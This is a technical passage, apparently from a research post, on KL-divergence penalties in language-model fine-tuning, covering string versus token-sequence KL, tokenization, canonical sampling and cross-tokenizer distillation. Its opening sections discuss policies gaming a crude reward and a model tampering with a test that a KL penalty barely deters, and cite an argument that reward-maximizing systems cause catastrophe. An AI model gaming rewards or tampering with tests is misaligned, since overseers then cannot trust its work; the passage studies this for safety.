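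GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without raising the total budget, silences did not become less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. The average divergence per token fell, but the longer episodes only left more tokens after the switch.

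With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the model does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people the model imitates. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

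The reward was deliberately crude, and most developers would notice a silent teacher. The finding about how the KL penalty was distributed applies more widely, because any behaviour that the reference model readily continues is penalised mainly when it starts.

### What closeness does prevent

The same arithmetic explains why the penalty is good at preventing gibberish. Text that adds 5 nats at every token adds 1,000 nats over 200 tokens, and a policy that wrote it in only a tenth of its responses would still have a string KL of about 100 nats. Fluent text that leads to a bad action can add much less. If the reference model decides to tamper with a test once in 10,000 attempts and then carries out the plan competently, making the decision certain adds 9.21 nats, and the well-written paragraphs that follow add nothing. A strong penalty can therefore keep every sentence natural while doing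 little to prevent bad actions.

A policy with a small KL divergence from a good reference model can't easily adopt a plan that is very unlikely under that model, however much reward the plan would earn. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of KL over total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two models give to any event. With a total variation limit of 0.1, a policy could do anything in a tenth of its responses. If a behaviour has probability $e^{-200}$ under the reference model, producing it in a tenth of responses would require a KL divergence of nearly 20 nats. Any finite KL limit also rules out behaviour that has probability zero under the reference model.

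*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe by maximizing almost any reward that people could realistically specify. But it also proves that, under suitable conditions, optimizing even a crude reward can improve on the starting policy if a KL term keeps the system close to that policy. The proof shows that such a reward exists, but not that a developer would find it.

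It is harder to tell how much the explicit penalty contributes to the good behaviour of existing models. Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalized policy did write nonsense, but it was a small model trained against a classifier that was easy to fool. The DAPO model was trained without a KL penalty and still matched its base model closely at most positions. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has. Starting from a good model and making limited updates also keeps a policy close to that model. In the GPT-3 experiments, stopping early gave as good a true score as the penalty did.

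## Can divergence be measured or controlled over strings directly?

Divergence can be measured or controlled over strings directly, but for ordinary models the result is only an estimate. No known method can efficiently add up the probabilities of all the tokenizations of a long string, so researchers sample some of them, follow only the most likely ones, or prevent the model from generating non-canonical sequences. If both models generate only canonical sequences, the token-sequence KL equals the string KL, so ordinary training code can already estimate the string KL.

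### Why the sum is hard

Counting the tokenizations of a string is easy. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* describes a diagram with a point for each position in the string and an arrow for each token that fits between two positions. Each route from start to end is a tokenization. With the vocabulary a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, the string "cab" has four routes: cab, ca + b, c + ab, and c + a + b. The number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the string, but a program can count them by handling each arrow once.

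If each token's probability depended only on the token before it, a program could add up the probabilities of all the routes in much the same way. But a language model's next-token probabilities depend on every earlier token, so two routes that meet halfway through a string can give different probabilities to the same continuation. The program therefore has to follow them separately.

Geh and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any tokenization of a given string has a probability above a given positive threshold under a given language model. They also prove that computing the string's total probability over all tokenizations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Both proofs turn a logical formula into a string and a language model, so that the tokenization of each piece of the string represents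 setting a variable to true or false. A sufficiently probable tokenization exists only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, and the number of settings that do can be calculated from the total probability.

These worst-case results imply that, unless P = NP, no efficient exact method works for every model and every string. Good approximations may still be possible for trained models, which usually concentrate a string's probability on relatively few tokenizations.

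### Sampling tokenizations

Estimating the string KL requires the total probability of each sampled text under both the policy and the reference model. Importance sampling, which researchers used to score existing text, gives an unbiased estimate of each probability. If the word-by-word program from Chirkova and colleagues treated the whole text as a single block, one draw would give the exact probability, but the program would first have to score every tokenization.

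The method requires a lot of computation. For a 600-word text, with up to 128 tokenizations per word and 30 draws, the program may have to score 2.3 million short token sequences. It must also process the words in order, whereas ordinary scoring handles all positions in a text in parallel. Chirkova and colleagues intend the method for analysis, not production.

It also loses the guarantee that the estimate is, on average, at least the string KL. The logarithm of a noisy unbiased estimate is too low on average. The string KL estimate subtracts one such logarithm from another, so it can be too high or too low on average.

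Estimating the ratio of the two probabilities directly would keep the guarantee. Suppose a program could draw tokenizations $y$ of a text $s$ as often as the policy itself uses them. Then

$$\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(s)}{P(s)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

The negative logarithm of this average is the log-ratio used in the string KL. The usual k1 estimate is the same calculation with a single draw, the tokens that the policy sampled. Averaging more draws before taking the logarithm lowers the expected result towards the string KL, but never below it.

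In the earlier example with the strings A and B, the string KL is 1.61 nats, but the estimate averages 3.82 nats with one draw per text and 2.71 with 30. Thirty draws are too few because the policy uses the canonical spelling of B only 2% of the time, and that spelling accounts for nearly all of the reference model's probability for B. The rollout already provides one draw, but sampling more from exactly the right distribution is hard in general.

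### Letting the model write only canonical sequences

If the sampler allows only canonical sequences from both models, the spelling term is zero, because each string has only one possible spelling.

If only the policy is restricted, it spells every string $s$ as $c(s)$, and the reference model gives that spelling the probability $P_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\kappa_{\text{ref}}(s)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[-\log \kappa_{\text{ref}}(s)\big].$$

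The token-sequence KL is still an upper bound on the string KL, and the gap between them depends on which texts the policy writes. Based on measurements of existing 800-token texts, this gap would be about 1.8 nats for BLOOM on French and 11 nats for GPT-2 on Wikipedia. The penalty would therefore slightly discourage texts with rare words, which the reference model is more likely to split into tokens in several ways.

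A developer can shrink this excess. The restricted policy's probability for a string is its probability for the canonical tokenization, so only the reference model's total probability for the string is unknown. Adding the reference model's probabilities for the canonical tokenization and any other distinct tokenizations of the string gives a lower bound on that total, and hence a tighter upper bound on the string KL.

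In their work on canonical byte-pair encodings, Vieira and colleagues give three ways to impose the restriction. The first, global conditioning, discards every non-canonical response and samples again. It preserves the relative probabilities of canonical sequences, but needs $1/Z$ attempts per response on average, where $Z$ is the canonicality rate. At the 38% rate estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is 2.6 attempts. The number of attempts rises quickly if long responses are rarely canonical.

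If the reference model is conditioned in the same way, the penalty measures divergence from a slightly different model. The restricted policy's string KL from the original reference model is at most its KL from the conditioned model plus $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the rate at which the original model's strings meet the condition. At a rate of 38%, the extra term is at most 0.97 nats.

Local masking removes the offending tokens at each step. It needs only one attempt, but it can change the relative probabilities of canonical sequences, which Vieira and colleagues call warping. In the earlier example, a model writes A half the time and splits the other half between two spellings of B. Global conditioning made A twice as likely as B. With local masking, A and B keep half each if the wrong spelling of B can be recognized only after the model has started writing B, so in this case warping preserves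 the distribution over strings.

Warping also helped on some real text. Vieira and colleagues compared the two methods by log-loss on held-out text. Global conditioning did better on newspaper sentences for all six models, but local masking did better on Wikipedia for five of the six. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Wikipedia, local masking lowered the loss by 2.4 bits per string, compared with 1.4 for global conditioning. A program can also correct for warping by drawing several masked samples and choosing among them with suitable weights, though this takes more computation than generating one sample.

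The third method fine-tunes the model with the mask built in, so the network no longer has to use its parameters to learn which sequences are canonical. Vieira and colleagues tried this on two small GPT-2 models. Their objective includes a KL penalty towards the original, unrestricted model, so only the policy is restricted. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the log-loss with or without the mask. With a weak enough penalty, the mask gave a further, smaller reduction.

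Chatzi and colleagues make local masking faster by avoiding a check of the whole vocabulary at every step. Their sampler adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability, ranks the tokens by the result, and takes the first one that keeps the sequence canonical. This gives exactly the same probabilities as removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling. Because models rarely favour a non-canonical token, the sampler usually needs only one check. For byte-pair encoding, the check can be limited to the last token and the candidate. (Rules that cut text into chunks before encoding cause occasional errors in such a test, and Vieira and colleagues kept a list of exceptions to avoid wrongly rejecting canonical pairs.)

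The table gives results for German, with ordinary sampling first and canonical sampling second. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B score | Llama time per token (ms) | Qwen2.5-7B score | Qwen time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.72 / 0.70 | 19 / 20 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 18 / 19 |
| Spell checking | 0.62 / 0.61 | 20 / 23 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 18 / 18 |
| Rephrasing | 0.84 / 0.84 | 20 / 20 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 18 / 20 |
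| School mathematics | 0.37 / 0.37 | 20 / 21 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 18 / 20 |

The differences in score are about the size of the uncertainty in each score. They apply only to outputs that were non-canonical under ordinary sampling, since the two methods otherwise produce identical text from the same random numbers. Only 6% of Llama's translations were affected, so a loss of 0.02 on those lowers the overall average by about 0.001. The slowdown was at most 15%.

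In reinforcement learning with local masking, the trainer must also apply the mask when it computes log-probabilities. Otherwise it computes them under the unmasked policy, even though the tokens were sampled from the masked one. Ignoring top-p sampling in the trainer causes the same error.

### Predicting one byte at a time

A token model can also be converted into one that predicts the next character or byte. Each string has only one byte sequence, so the chain rule gives the string KL as a sum over bytes. Each term compares the two models' next-byte distributions after a prefix sampled from the policy.

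In their paper on character-level models, Vieira and colleagues illustrate the conversion with GPT-2 and the prefix "Hello, worl". The tokenizer encodes the last word as " wor" + "l". Given those tokens, the model's most likely continuation is "wide", producing the misspelling "worlwide". Training text rarely has this split, because the tokenizer encodes " world" as a single token.

The conversion instead considers every token sequence that spells the prefix and stops at the first token that reaches or passes its end. There are 36,608 of these. The sequence "Hello" + "," + " world" has 98.2% of their total probability, and the one ending in " worldwide" has 0.7%. Others spell "Hello" with two tokens. To find the probability that the next character is "d", the program computes the total for "Hello, world" in the same way and divides it by the total for "Hello, worl", which gives a value close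 to 1.

To build the list, the program goes through the text one character at a time and drops any sequence whose next character doesn't match the text. When a sequence runs out of characters, the program runs the language model and extends the sequence with every token whose first character matches the next one in the text. The full list can grow exponentially, so a practical version keeps only the $K$ most probable candidates, counting those that differ only in an unfinished last token as one. The running time then grows in proportion to the length of the text. On four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the error largely stopped falling once $K$ reached 8, although Vieira and colleagues measured it against a run with $K = 128$ rather than the exact answer.

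Dropping candidates makes the total for each prefix too low, so a KL computed from the converted models only approximates the string KL and may be above or below it.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) avoids listing exponentially many token sequences by assuming that the model gives non-canonical sequences no probability. In one example, only three token sequences cover the prefix "yummy": "yum" + "my", "yum" + "myu", and "yum" + "m" + "yum". The method works backwards, trying each place where the last token could start. The text before it has only one canonical tokenization, which the tokenizer supplies. After the initial search, each further byte needs only a constant number of model runs, but a token usually contains several bytes, so generation is still slower than generating token by token.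 The method is exact only for models that satisfy the assumption. Applied to an ordinary model, it ignores the probability of non-canonical sequences, which is why the string KL differs from the canonical-only score.

Converting a model in this way has little effect on most benchmark scores. Phan and colleagues report that Mistral-7B scored 62.1% on a general knowledge test both before and after conversion. Some scores fell further, such as that of the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems, which dropped from 32.3% to 28.7%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes another exact conversion, which nearly matched the original token model in bits per character over 100,000 documents.

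Another conversion takes less compute because it needs only one run of the model over the text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "Tiramisu" as an example. After the tokens "T" and "iram", the model gives the token "isu" a probability of 0.5, and "isk" and "is" 0.125 each. Once the bytes "is" have appeared, an approximate version leaves out the possibility that the token has already ended, and gives "u" a probability of 0.8 and "k" 0.2. An exact version adds an end-of-token symbol to the byte vocabulary. It gives "u" 0.667, and "k" and the new symbol 0.167 each.

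The exact version preserves all the information in the token distribution, which Marathe and colleagues wanted for training smaller models. But it doesn't measure the string KL, because the extra symbol records where every token ends. "The" and "T" + "he" therefore become different sequences again, and a KL computed over such sequences is the token-sequence KL.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

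Two models with different vocabularies have no token-sequence KL in the usual sense, because they generate different sets of token sequences. They can still have a string KL, since both generate the same kind of text. This mismatch in vocabularies arises in distillation, where developers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher that may use another tokenizer.

In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) translate the teacher's next-token distribution into the student's vocabulary. The student generates a response and the teacher scores its text. At each position, they assign the probability of each teacher token to the longest student token it begins with. If two teacher tokens with probabilities of 0.17 and 0.09 both map to the student's token "bell", the student's target for "bell" is 0.26. Any probability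 that matches no student token goes into a separate category, so none is lost.

This translation is exact at more than 99% of positions, assuming the student always takes the longest token that fits. Elsewhere, a single student token covers several teacher tokens. For example, the student has one token for the marker that closes its reasoning, while the teacher needs three. If the program used only the probability of the teacher's next token, it would give the marker almost no probability, and the student would learn never to stop reasoning. The program therefore multiplies the teacher's probabilities for the three successive tokens. The teacher might also produce the same marker with other tokens, so the product is a lower bound on the marker's probability. The method also conditions on only one tokenization of the preceding text, so even at the exact positions it leaves out other tokenizations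 that the string KL would include.

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen student with three different teachers. The student's average scores on six mathematics and programming benchmarks were 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points above those of the strongest competing method. These gains used the best of three divergences, chosen using the same benchmark scores. With the default divergence, the gains were 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points.

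In one run, the method cut the share of the student's programs that passed their tests from 49% to 9%, and 84% of code blocks had indentation errors. The damage came from positions where the student had written only spaces or tabs. Tokenizers group whitespace differently, so even though the method worked with bytes, the target at these positions reflected both how the teacher indents code and how it splits whitespace into tokens. Leaving out these positions, about 3.5% of those in code, prevented the collapse, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not.

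In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the character-level algorithm with $K = 10$ to compute the teacher's next-byte probabilities. They give the student a temporary second output layer that predicts up to ten bytes at once, because translating the teacher's probabilities back into the student's vocabulary would require probabilities for 30,000 to 250,000 tokens at every position. Training minimizes the KL between the teacher's and student's byte predictions, along with the ordinary losses for predicting the next token and byte.

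The results were mixed. When Singh and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the tokenizer of Qwen2, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 60.5% to 58.3%, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.3% to 30.6%. The best competing method scored 62.8% on following instructions. In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned from a mathematics model. It scored 62.6% on school mathematics, compared with 59.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, but on harder problems it scored 20.1%, compared with 22.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

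The loss includes a KL over bytes, but a small byte-level KL would not bound the finished student's KL over strings. The student's byte predictions come from a temporary layer that predicts a token's later bytes without seeing its earlier ones, whereas the teacher's probabilities depend on those earlier bytes. Singh and colleagues also remove this layer after training, so the student generates text with its token layer, whose distribution the byte-level KL did not measure.

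The approximation may also be too coarse for a KL penalty. Singh and colleagues report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0045 between their byte probabilities and those from a more precise run. If this is an average per byte, it adds up to about 0.02 over a token of 4.5 bytes. Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL are different measures, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning may differ from the reference model by only 0.005 nats per token. The two models' errors would have to cancel almost completely for the estimate to be useful.

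### Counting what changes on re-encoding

A training program can keep its usual penalty and separately monitor which tokens the policy uses to spell its text. It decodes each rollout, encodes the text again, and compares the new tokens with the sampled ones. This requires no extra model runs, and because the full tokenizer can be run on finished rollouts, it avoids the errors of tests that look at only two tokens.

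The share of unchanged rollouts estimates the policy's canonicality rate on its own text. If none of 1,000 rollouts changes, the true rate of non-canonical rollouts is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The program should take the same measurement before the first update, when the policy is still a copy of the reference model. It should also measure each language separately, because normal rates differ so much between languages.

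The number of changed rollouts does not bound the error of the canonical-only score. Suppose 99% of a policy's texts are always canonical, but the other 1% have a canonical share of only $e^{-100}$. The check would flag one rollout in a hundred, yet the score could understate the string KL by one nat. The number of changed tokens is therefore also worth reporting.

The program can also score the flagged rollouts a second time with both models, using the re-encoded tokens. Unflagged rollouts have the same log-ratio either way, so this gives the canonical-only score for the whole batch with little extra computation. In the example with A and B, the check would flag 49% of rollouts, and the two averages would be 3.82 and −0.34 nats. If a gap between the averages persists over many rollouts, the two models no longer split the same texts into tokens in the same way.
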